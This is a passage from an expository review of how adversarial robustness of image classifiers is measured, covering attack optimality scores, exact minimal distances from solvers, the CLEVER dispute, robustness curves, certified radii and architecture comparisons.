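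An attack can score close to 1 even if it overshoots every distance substantially. If three correctly classified images have shortest known distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 4, then ε₀ = 4 and A* = 2. An attack that overshoots each distance by 20 per cent finds 0.6, 1.8 and 4.8. The last value counts as 4 because it exceeds ε₀, so A = 2.13 and the score is 0.93. The best L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, DDN and a version of the fixed-size attack APGD, both scored 0.929, but the distances there have a different spread, so that score does not imply a 20 per cent overshoot. A* is based on the shortest distances found by the attacks tested, so it is itself only an upper bound on the true value.

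No attack reached a perfect score in any norm. The best attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 0.984 in L0, 0.932 in L1 and 0.976 in L∞, each with a different algorithm. Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, as DDN does, and most reduce their step size as they run. DeepFool was among the five worst in L2, with scores of 0.41 and 0.32 in two libraries.

Implementations of the same algorithm sometimes differed more than different algorithms did. In L1, the original code for APGD scored about 0.91, and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 0.26. Cinà and colleagues found that the toolbox restarts the attack from five random points by default instead of one, so the attack runs out of passes before it has tried smaller perturbations. On ImageNet in L2, the original code scored only 0.36, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 0.96. The original used cross-entropy,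 and AdvLib used a loss built from differences between logits. This choice of loss also mattered in Carlini and Wagner's comparison.

Some attack implementations did not work reliably. Torchattacks' DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and Foolbox's FMN crashed in L0. The original code for the boundary walk crashed unless every image had a misclassified starting point. Foolbox's version, run with default settings, changed the predicted label of only 38 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images in L2, although the attack had given the shortest distances in its inventors' tests.

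In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran no new experiments but named three recurring faults in robustness tests: mismatched models and metrics, rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and unequal computation. Their concern is partly legal, since the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and a certificate based on a weak attack would mean little. They sensibly advise auditing the implementation before trusting the number, but this does not help with the averages from 2014, because neither paper's protocol mentions any code.

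### Exact distances on small networks

For a small enough network, a solver can find the true minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Given an image, a wrong label and a distance, Reluplex either proves that no image within that distance receives that label or returns one that does. Repeating this test while bisecting on the distance finds the minimum to within 0.001.

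Their MNIST network had 24 neurons in each layer and an accuracy of 97 per cent. They paired each of ten digits with all nine wrong labels and took the starting distances from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Even on a network this small, the solver finished only 38 of the 90 cases for L∞ and 6 for L1 before time ran out.

In the 38 finished cases, the attack's average L∞ distance was 0.042 and the average true minimum was 0.038. The true minimum was on average about 12 per cent shorter per case, and in many cases it was 30 or 40 per cent shorter. Gradient descent had gone in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. A small step towards the true answer corrected this, but random steps did not help much, so restarting the attack from random points is not a reliable fix.

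Carlini and colleagues repeated the measurement on an adversarially trained copy of the network. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, the average true minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone would have given 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3. It overestimated the distance for both networks by about the same proportion, so the ratio between them was nearly correct. The overall average does not show that adversarial training reduced the minimum distance in seven of the 35 cases, by an average of 13 per cent.

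These results are reassuring about strong attacks on tiny networks, but they do not carry over to larger ones, as the disagreement between 3.24 and 1.15 shows. They also leave out the cases the solver did not finish, which were probably not typical. Over all 90 cases on the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.063, about 1.5 times the average for the finished cases.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact answers two to three orders of magnitude faster. A mixed-integer program combines linear conditions with variables that can only be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input x, known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output y is then fixed by one on–off variable a, equal to 0 or 1, and four conditions:

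y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the second and third conditions force y = 0. When a = 1, the first and fourth force y = x. A solver can then minimise the distance to the original image over all these variables at once.

Exact measurement is feasible because most ReLUs never switch near a given image. If the lower bound l on a neuron's input is above zero, or the upper bound u is below zero, the neuron needs no on–off variable. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with a certified defence, only 121 on average could switch within an L∞ distance of 0.1, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds per image. In a network with the same architecture but ordinary adversarial training, 546 could switch, and the solver needed 136 seconds. How easily the distance can be measured exactly therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained. Training with a certified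 defence does not guarantee a fast measurement, however. One network with only 500 ReLUs, trained with a different certified defence, took 312 seconds per image.

Exact answers also show what a fixed-size attack misses. Tjeng and colleagues compared their results with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard fixed-size attack. On one MNIST network at an L∞ size of 0.1, the error rate was 4.1 per cent under PGD, but the true rate was 4.4 per cent. On a version trained for changes of up to 0.4 and tested at that size, the rate was 39 per cent under PGD, but the true rate was 49 per cent. The images PGD missed tended to have minimal distances only just below the limit.

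Exact distances can be used as a score for comparing networks. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) averaged exact L∞ distances over 100 images, with a random target for each. For a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, trained on small pictures of clothing, cutting the number of input pixels from 784 to 50 raised the average by almost 90 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 10 per cent. This is the same kind of comparison as in 2014, but without attack error. Network size still limits the exact approach. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) looked for exact L1 minima and could find them only for its smaller MNIST networks with all the methods it compared.

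### Bounds from below, and the dispute over CLEVER

A certified lower bound is faster to compute than the exact minimum because the method doesn't follow every on–off pattern. It encloses all the outputs the network could produce in a simpler, larger region and proves that the label cannot change anywhere in it. The extra space in that region makes the proven distance shorter than the true minimum. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified L∞ bound was less than half the true minimum. On Carlini and colleagues' network, the distance found by a strong attack was off by only about 12 per cent. The two experiments used different networks, but they suggest that the attack gives the closer estimate where gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples, although it doesn't prove, as a certificate does, that the label is safe within a given distance.

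Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to get a figure from below for networks of any size. Let f_c be the logit of the predicted label and f_j the logit of a rival. If the gap between them can shrink by at most L_j per unit of distance anywhere near the image, then

minimal distance ≥ min over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j.

For a linear classifier, L_j is constant and the formula gives the exact distance. For a deep network, L_j is the largest slope of the gap anywhere within some radius, and nobody can check every point. The CLEVER score estimates L_j by sampling. The method computes the slope at 1,024 random points, keeps the largest value, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper limit to the 500 maxima and uses that limit as L_j. This takes 512,000 gradients for one image and one target, compared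 with at most 200,000 in Carlini and Wagner's search over constants.

CLEVER scores were below the attack distances in most cases, as estimates of a lower bound should be. For an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, the average untargeted CLEVER score was 0.72 in L2, and Carlini and Wagner's attack gave an average distance of 1.50. If both were true bounds, the average minimal distance would lie between them.

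But CLEVER is an estimate and is sometimes too high. For up to 25 per cent of the images tested on Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, it exceeded the distance of an adversarial example that the attack had already found, which no true lower bound can do. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small. For an MNIST network with capped ReLUs and random targets, however, the average CLEVER score was 2.57, about a third higher than the attack's average distance of 1.92.

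Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that the problem is one of principle. The paper's example adds a rounding step in front of a fragile network, which rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit. The picture hardly changes, and the network is as easy to fool as before. But the rounded value is constant between jumps, so the slope is zero at practically every point a program could sample, and CLEVER would therefore rate the network as extremely robust. The theory behind the score excludes functions with jumps, but Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which the theory allows. If the ramps are narrow enough, the randomly sampled points will almost surely miss them.

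He added that ordinary computer arithmetic can have the same effect by accident, when a neuron saturates and its slope rounds to zero, and that the user would get a good score without any warning. The capped ReLUs fit this pattern because a neuron at its cap has zero slope, but nobody has shown that this is what raised their scores.

Random sampling has another weakness in high dimensions. Weng and colleagues drew their points uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the image. In 784 dimensions, 99 per cent of the ball's volume lies more than 4.97 from its centre. Almost every sampled slope therefore comes from a point in a random direction, several times farther from the image than the boundary is, and the sampling could easily miss a steep patch close to the image.

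Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for a network's own designers, who know about any rounding step and can work around it. Since rounding barely changes the image, the program can apply it on the forward pass and ignore it when computing the gradient. CLEVER also uses logits, which avoids the softmax saturation that protected distilled networks. They tested the workaround on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet photographs. The masking steps no longer raised the score, which for random targets averaged 0.36 without rounding, 0.26 with the colours reduced to 3 bits, and 0.28 with JPEG compression.

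This workaround answers the staircase example, but it requires someone to know where the masking is, and Goodfellow's broader objection was about masking that nobody has noticed. The result is also still an estimate rather than a bound. Weng and colleagues claimed too much when they wrote that the concerns could be "safely eliminated".

Masking can also be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a way to measure it without designing a new attack for each network. Partial masking is harder to detect from an average distance than total masking, because the attack still succeeds but finds a longer perturbation than necessary. The contractive networks of 2014 could be partially masked, since their penalty acts close to where an attack begins. The attack succeeded on every image, but the perturbations it found could all be somewhat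 too long, and the fixed-constant protocol has no step that would reveal this.

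## What an average distance hides

Even if an attack found the exact minimal distance for every image, the average would leave out a lot, because very different sets of distances can have the same mean.

### The mean as an area

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed plotting robustness as a curve over all perturbation sizes instead of reporting it at a single size. They plot the share of images an attacker can get misclassified. The curves below plot the remaining share, called robust accuracy, against the permitted size ε.

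Let dᵢ be the minimal distance of image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the classifier already gets the image wrong. Let 1[dᵢ > ε] equal 1 when dᵢ is larger than ε and 0 otherwise. Then

dᵢ = ∫₀^∞ 1[dᵢ > ε] dε, and therefore

(1/n) Σ dᵢ = ∫₀^∞ (1/n) Σ 1[dᵢ > ε] dε = ∫₀^∞ (robust accuracy at ε) dε.

The mean minimal distance is the area under the robustness curve. For the earlier distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 4, the curve stays at 1 for a width of 0.5, at two thirds for a width of 1 and at one third for a width of 2.5. The area is 0.5 + 0.67 + 0.83 = 2, which is also the mean.

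Gu and Rigazio could therefore have plotted a curve for each of their 15 averages without running another attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says the curve is the most useful plot for attacks without a size limit, and the mean or median distance is the most useful single number.

### Equal means, different curves

The two models below have the same mean distance over five images.

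| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 2.0, 6.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lower quartile | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at 1.5 | 100% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at 3 | 0% | 20% |

An attacker limited to changes of size 1.5 can't fool model A at all but can fool model B on three images out of five. Model B is ahead at size 3 because one of its images is 6.0 from the boundary. That image contributes 60 per cent of B's total distance. Moving it to 8.0 would raise B's mean by 20 per cent without hindering any attacker limited to changes smaller than 6.

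Distances that long are of doubtful value. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that the closest two images of different digits among 10,000 MNIST images are 3.03 apart in L2. A classifier that keeps its label for every change of up to size 6 to one of these images gives both the same label, so it must get at least one wrong.

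The median is the perturbation size at which robust accuracy falls to one half. It doesn't depend on how far away the farthest images are, so moving B's last image to 8.0 leaves it at 1.0. If a failed attack counts as an infinite distance, the median stays finite as long as fewer than half the attacks fail, but a single failure makes the mean infinite. Leaving out the failures keeps the mean finite but can make a weak attack look strong.

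But the median is equally insensitive to the smallest distances. Model B's two shortest distances could shrink to 0.01 without changing its median. For security, a low quantile is probably more informative. For example, at least 90 per cent of the images keep their label under any perturbation smaller than the tenth percentile. No single quantile replaces the curve, but two or three would have distinguished A from B.

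### Leaving out the misclassified images

The average distance equals the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size only if misclassified images count as having distance zero. If a study drops those images instead, it reports the mean over all images divided by the accuracy. A model can then get a higher average by misclassifying images that it would otherwise have classified correctly with a small distance.

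Suppose model B's boundary shifts so that B misclassifies the two images nearest to it, while the other three distances stay the same. Counting the errors as zeros lowers the mean from 2.0 to 1.8. Excluding them raises the mean from 2.0 to 3.0 and the median from 1.0 to 2.0, even though the model has become worse.

Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which, like the measure used by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses the classifier's original prediction instead of the true label. Under this definition, a misclassified image far from the decision boundary raises the average distance. For the 2014 networks, which had clean error rates of at most 2.3 per cent, excluding misclassified images instead of counting their distances as zero would raise the average by at most about 2 per cent.

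### Frequency and severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, split the distances into two statistics. They start from pointwise robustness, their name for an image's minimal distance d(x), which they measure in L∞. They then pick a threshold ε beyond which they no longer care about adversarial examples, and define

adversarial frequency = P[d(x) ≤ ε],

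adversarial severity = E[d(x) given that d(x) ≤ ε].

Frequency is the share of images with an adversarial example within ε. Severity is the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example, averaged over those images only, so a smaller number is worse. Bastani and colleagues set ε to 20 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.08 on the 0–1 scale.

They rank frequency first because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time, and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. Another reason for this order is that severity can get worse when a network improves. For example, distances of 5, 15 and 30 give a frequency of two thirds and a severity of 10. If the middle distance grows to 25, the frequency halves, but the severity worsens to 5 because only the nearest image is still inside the threshold.

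Papers define adversarial severity differently. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) credits the measure to Bastani and colleagues but defines it as the expected minimal distance over all inputs, with no threshold. For distances of 5, 15 and 30, this ordinary mean is 16.7, while a threshold that excludes only the 30 gives 10.

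Bastani and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST to compare the 2013 L-BFGS attack, including its search over c, with a new attack based on linear programming. The new attack searches only the region where each ReLU stays on or off as it was for the original image. The network is linear in that region, so a solver can find the nearest point there with the runner-up label. Both attacks took about 1.5 seconds per image.

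They then used each attack to make adversarial versions of the training images, added these to the training set and continued training. The table gives the results after two rounds, with severity in pixel steps.

| Network | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
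| Trained on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Training on L-BFGS examples cut the adversarial frequency by a quarter when L-BFGS was used to measure it. The frequency barely fell when measured with the linear program, from 715 images in 10,000 to 697. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the attack that produced its training examples.

That conclusion is well supported, but the evidence for their own training method is weaker. Each retrained network has the lowest frequency under the attack that made its training examples, so the order of the two networks depends on which attack is used to measure them. The independent evidence for the network in the last row is its result under L-BFGS, where 112 images had an adversarial example within the threshold instead of 132. That network's severity, measured by the linear program, is slightly worse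 than the original's (11.7 against 12.4), even though its frequency is much lower. This would be expected if training had pushed some images just past the threshold.

A weaker attack would have missed the problem. The fast gradient sign method, with steps of 20, found only one adversarial example in the whole MNIST test set.

Severity was more useful on CIFAR-10. Retraining a 23-layer network reduced the frequency only from 61.5 to 59.6 per cent, but improved the severity from 2.8 to 3.9. Most images remained vulnerable, although the attacker needed larger changes.

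The 2014 contractive networks were not trained on adversarial examples, so they could not have overfitted in this way. The autoencoders in the same paper were trained on them, and seemed robust until Gu and Rigazio generated new adversarial examples against the combined networks.

### Rankings that depend on the permitted size

The robust-accuracy curves of real networks often cross. Risse and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same small convolutional architecture but different training. The table shows their robust accuracy at three L∞ perturbation sizes, all within the range used in published evaluations.

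| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss from a provable defence | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can switch ranks any number of times as the perturbation size grows. For any two finite sets of sizes with no size in common, they construct a data distribution and two classifiers such that one has the lower error at every size in the first set and the other has the lower error at every size in the second.

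In a survey of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at a single perturbation size. Testing at a single size also encourages a kind of overfitting, since a training method can move the boundary just past that size. Two of the curves plotted in the same study, for networks trained on MNIST and on pictures of clothing, bend near the size targeted in training.

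An average distance is harder to game in this way because it has no threshold, but it still depends on the norm, even for linear classifiers. The weight vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so images with equal scores are equally far from the two classifiers' boundaries in L2. In L∞, the distance is the absolute score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 7 for the first classifier and 5 for the second, so the first classifier's distances are 29 per cent shorter.

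Some benchmarks report accuracy curves. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 defences with 15 attacks and plotted accuracy against both the permitted perturbation size and the attack strength, which for iterative attacks was the number of iterations. RobustBench still ranks models by robust accuracy at one perturbation size.

### Thirty defences in four norms

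In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues measured how much that choice of size affects the ranking. They tested 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each, under the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

For every image, they ran several minimum-norm attacks and kept the shortest distance that any of them found. They chose the attacks from seven algorithms, including DDN, FMN, ALMA and a new version of APGD that shrinks or expands its permitted radius as it runs. Every algorithm could also target one of the nine most likely wrong labels, and all except DDN and ALMA could start from random points. A greedy procedure divided a fixed number of passes through the model among the attacks. It started with no attacks and repeatedly added whichever extra passes raised AttackBench's optimality score most per pass. This gave three nested ensembles with up to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000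 passes per image.

Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The two groups' average optimality scores were within 0.4 percentage points of each other, so the choice of attacks did not depend much on the particular models.

They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack, which measures robust accuracy at one perturbation size at a time and gives no distances. To get a curve, they ran AutoAttack at ten sizes per model and drew straight lines between the results. The table counts the held-out models on which the largest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

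| Norm | Whole curve (optimality score) | Reference size only (robust accuracy) | Average difference in robust accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The largest difference was for an ImageNet network from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which had an L2 robust accuracy of 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent under the ensemble. AutoAttack has no L0 version to compare with.

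The ensembles are clearly stronger in L2. In L∞, the norm that most defences and benchmarks use, AutoAttack remains slightly better at its usual perturbation size. Part of the ensembles' lead over the whole curve may also come from the straight lines drawn between AutoAttack's measured points, which make it look weaker wherever the actual curve falls below them. The compute is also hard to compare. At its reference size, AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 passes per image on the held-out models, fewer than the largest ensemble, but it would need a new run for each additional point on the curve.

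The defences' rankings changed with the permitted perturbation size. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places, and under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. These shifts come from AutoAttack's own results, so they don't depend on the new ensembles.

Changing the norm had a similar effect. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first in L∞ had been adversarially trained in that norm, and it ranked 13th in L0, 14th in L1 and 16th in L2. A model trained in L1 ranked first in L1 and third in L0 and L2, but 16th in L∞. The ImageNet rankings were more consistent, with the same three models in the top four in every norm.

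### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models without choosing a size, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary best defence. For each image x, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves:

d*(x) = max over models g of d(x; g).

These distances define a reference curve called the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier, with both areas measured up to the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero. A model that was the most robust on every image would score 1.

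Both areas are means. The frontier's largest distance is at least as large as any model's, so the cut-off removes nothing from either curve, and

DOI(f) = mean of d(x; f) / mean of d*(x).

The index's denominator is the same for every model when the norm, pool of models and set of images are fixed. Judging by the published formulas, the index therefore ranks models exactly as average distortion does, provided that misclassified images count as zero. Its improvement over the 2014 score is in the distances, which come from several strong attacks instead of one attack with one constant.

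The index also has the weaknesses of a mean. If the pool contained only models A and B above, and their distances were listed for the same images in the same order, the frontier distances would be 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0. Their mean is 2.72, so both models would score 2.0/2.72, or 0.74.

Two real CIFAR-10 networks come close to this. At the usual perturbation size of 0.5, the one trained against L∞ perturbations has an L2 robust accuracy of 70.3 per cent, and the one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together has 58.9 per cent. Their curves cross at a larger size, and the first network's index, taken over the whole curve, is slightly lower, at 59.5 per cent compared with 60.4 per cent. Which network is more robust depends on what changes an attacker could make without anyone noticing, and the index doesn't take that into account.

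The case for the index is that it uses every distance, needs no arbitrary reference size and gives nearly the same ranking as the attacks get more computation. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the ranking was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. The other two showed only one tie and a few small swaps. This is good evidence that the ensembles had largely converged, though they all draw on the same pool of attacks and could all miss the same smaller perturbations.

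Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier depends on the models in the pool, so a score can change when someone adds a better defence. For a fixed set of distances, the existing models keep their order, but scores from different pools can't be compared. They also acknowledge that all the attacks use gradients, so the index may overstate the robustness of a defence that obscures them. Finally, they warn that the area under a curve doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small changes or large ones, and advise choosing a model based on the sizes of change that matter for the application.

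They suggest using the curves to save computation. Extra passes can only shorten the distances found, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes already lies entirely below an established model's curve after 12,000, running more passes on the new model can't reverse the order. A better attack could still reverse it by lowering the established model's curve, so the rule is safe for predicting what a 12,000-pass benchmark would report, but less reliable for deciding which model is truly more robust.

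### The average certified radius

A similar average has drawn sharper criticism in randomized smoothing, a method that gives provable distances for large networks. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. If that label has probability p > ½ under the noise, then no change with an L2 norm below

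R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The average certified radius is the mean of R over a dataset, with zero for misclassified images. It is therefore the area under a curve of certified accuracy, built from lower bounds on the distances instead of the upper bounds that attacks provide.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using average certified radius. Of the 13 papers they reviewed from leading conferences, seven claimed the best results to date based on this average, but none of the seven improved certified accuracy at every radius.

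Their first argument is that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high score. A classifier that always gives the same label has p = 1 everywhere. On images that really have that label, its certified radius grows without limit as the number of noise samples increases, so its mean radius does too, even though the radius is zero on all other images. They compare this classifier, on a balanced two-label problem with σ = 1, with one that has p = 0.9 for the correct label on every image. The constant classifier scores higher with 50 noise samples per image (0.565 to 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909) and with any larger number.

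The second argument is based on the steepness of Φ⁻¹ near p = 1. With the usual 100,000 samples, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising another image's p from 0 to 0.76 would add the same amount and turn an error into a correct, certified answer, but raising it only to 0.49 would add nothing.

To test whether this bias mattered in practice, Sun and colleagues built a training method that deliberately favours easy images. After a warm-up period, it discards the training images with low p, shows the network those of the remaining images with larger certified radii more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network on the easy ones. The table compares this method with plain Gaussian-noise training and the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5.

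| Training | Average certified radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS (best earlier average) | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Easy images favoured | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The method with the highest average was 9.4 percentage points less accurate at radius zero than plain noise training. It also had the highest average at the other two noise levels on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it reproduced 85 to 97 per cent of earlier methods' gain over plain noise training.

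The results for the separate components are less damning than the headline result. At σ = 0.5, discarding hard training images alone raised the average to 0.627. Accuracy at radius zero was 68.4 per cent, practically the same as with plain noise training, and certified accuracy was higher at every positive radius in the comparison. The large losses at small radii appeared when the search for difficult noise was added.

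The first argument carries over to average distortion. A constant classifier has no adversarial examples, so the minimal distance is infinite for every image it classifies correctly, and the mean is infinite too. The 2014 protocol avoids this extreme by requiring an error rate above 99 per cent on the altered images. The least accurate of the 2013 linear models is a milder case of the same problem, since it has the longest average distance of the six models. The second argument carries over only in part, because the steepness near p = 1 comes from the smoothing formula. An ordinary mean counts an extra 0.1 of distance equally wherever it occurs, but it still doesn't show whether a gain went to the images that needed it.

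Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the best certified accuracy at each radius when the number of noise samples is fixed, and with the full distribution of p when that number varies. They concede that the field has made progress, since newer methods certify more images at large radii. The number of samples varies partly because of the computing time required. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

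Later practice is mixed. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treats the average certified radius as important, alongside certified accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between inputs and supports this approach with good performance at both small and large radii.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the median radius and certified accuracy at two fixed radii. On one dataset, the median is 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1. With 200 noise samples, the largest radius the method can certify is about 1.8σ, so at least half of the inputs reached that ceiling. The median doubled because the noise doubled, as it would for any classifier with most of its inputs at the ceiling.

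## What a comparison of architectures can and cannot show

An average distance describes one trained network. Two networks with different architectures usually also differ in accuracy, size, input resolution, training recipe and random seed, and any of these can move the decision boundary. Attributing a gap in average distance to the architecture requires ruling out these other differences and checking that the attack doesn't overshoot more on one network than on the other.

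### Accuracy and distance in 18 ImageNet models

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) is the main large comparison of architectures by perturbation distance, and it covers 18 ImageNet classifiers. For each model, they started with the same 1,000 random validation images, removed those the model misclassified, and assigned each remaining image a random wrong label as its target. They measured L2 distances with Carlini and Wagner's attack, using bisection to find the penalty constant (a weight on the loss) instead of fixing it. For L∞ distances, they used an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. Both attacks succeeded almost every time, so failures hardly affect the average distances.

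More accurate models seemed to have shorter distances. For L∞, the fitted line was

distance = 0.029 ln(error) + 0.062,

where error is the share of test images the model misclassifies. Halving the error shortens the distance by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02. The line can't hold at every accuracy, because it reaches a distance of zero at an error of about 12 per cent.

The choice of models also guarantees the downward slope. Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six of the 18 models, those on the Pareto frontier, where no other model in the study was both more accurate and more robust. Of any two models on the frontier, the more accurate one always has the shorter distance, because otherwise it would be better on both measures and the other would not be on the frontier. The fit describes the best trade-offs available in 2018 and is not evidence that greater accuracy generally reduces robustness,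 although Su and colleagues drew that conclusion.

Leaving out misclassified images can favour the weaker models, so Su and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly and found the same trend.

Input resolution caused a subtler error. The models take images of different sizes, so Su and colleagues divided each L2 distance by the number of pixels, when they should have divided by its square root, as in the root-mean-square unit. Their unit halves the distance for a model that takes the same picture at twice the width and height. NASNet normally takes images 331 pixels wide and AlexNet 227, so this error alone would make NASNet look about 1.5 times more fragile. It can't explain the whole trend, because the L∞ line, which doesn't involve pixel counts, gives distances that differ by a factor of 3.5 at roughly these two models' error rates, 17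 and 43 per cent. A cleaner method is to attack the same original picture for every model, treat each model's resizing and rescaling as its first layer, and measure the change in the original pixels.

Su and colleagues also concluded that architecture matters more than size, because models of the same family had similar robustness whatever their depth. Their example would equally support the view that size helps, since AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, was the most robust and a MobileNet with 1.5 million was among the most fragile. The similarity within families is better evidence, but models in a family often share a training recipe as well as a design.

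Size and accuracy are hard to separate too. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small convolutional networks, with roughly ten thousand to a million parameters, five times each. Larger networks had a higher average of clean and robust accuracy, but the relationship weakened when Borji divided each network's results by its clean accuracy. Average distance can instead favour less accurate models, as with the heavily regularised linear model of 2013. The fairest comparisons are therefore between networks with nearly equal accuracy.

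### The training recipe

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) looked for a closely matched pair of networks. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them. Both networks were trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, and clean accuracy was 76.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 76.8 per cent for DeiT-S. Earlier studies had reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but they had compared ResNet-50 with a transformer of about 86 million parameters, and the two had different training data, schedules and augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

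At an L∞ size of 0.001, the transformer had slightly higher robust accuracy, at 22.1 per cent against 17.8. At 4/255 both scored zero. Adversarial training then gave the following results at 4/255.

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

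Replacing ReLU with GELU, which transformers use by default, closed a gap of nine percentage points, so attention was not responsible for it. Bai and colleagues count the activation function as part of the transformers' training recipe and conclude that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks. One could just as well count it as part of the architecture and conclude from the table that a small architectural detail matters a great deal.

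The effect of the activation depends on how the network is trained. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made the same swap in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, robust accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

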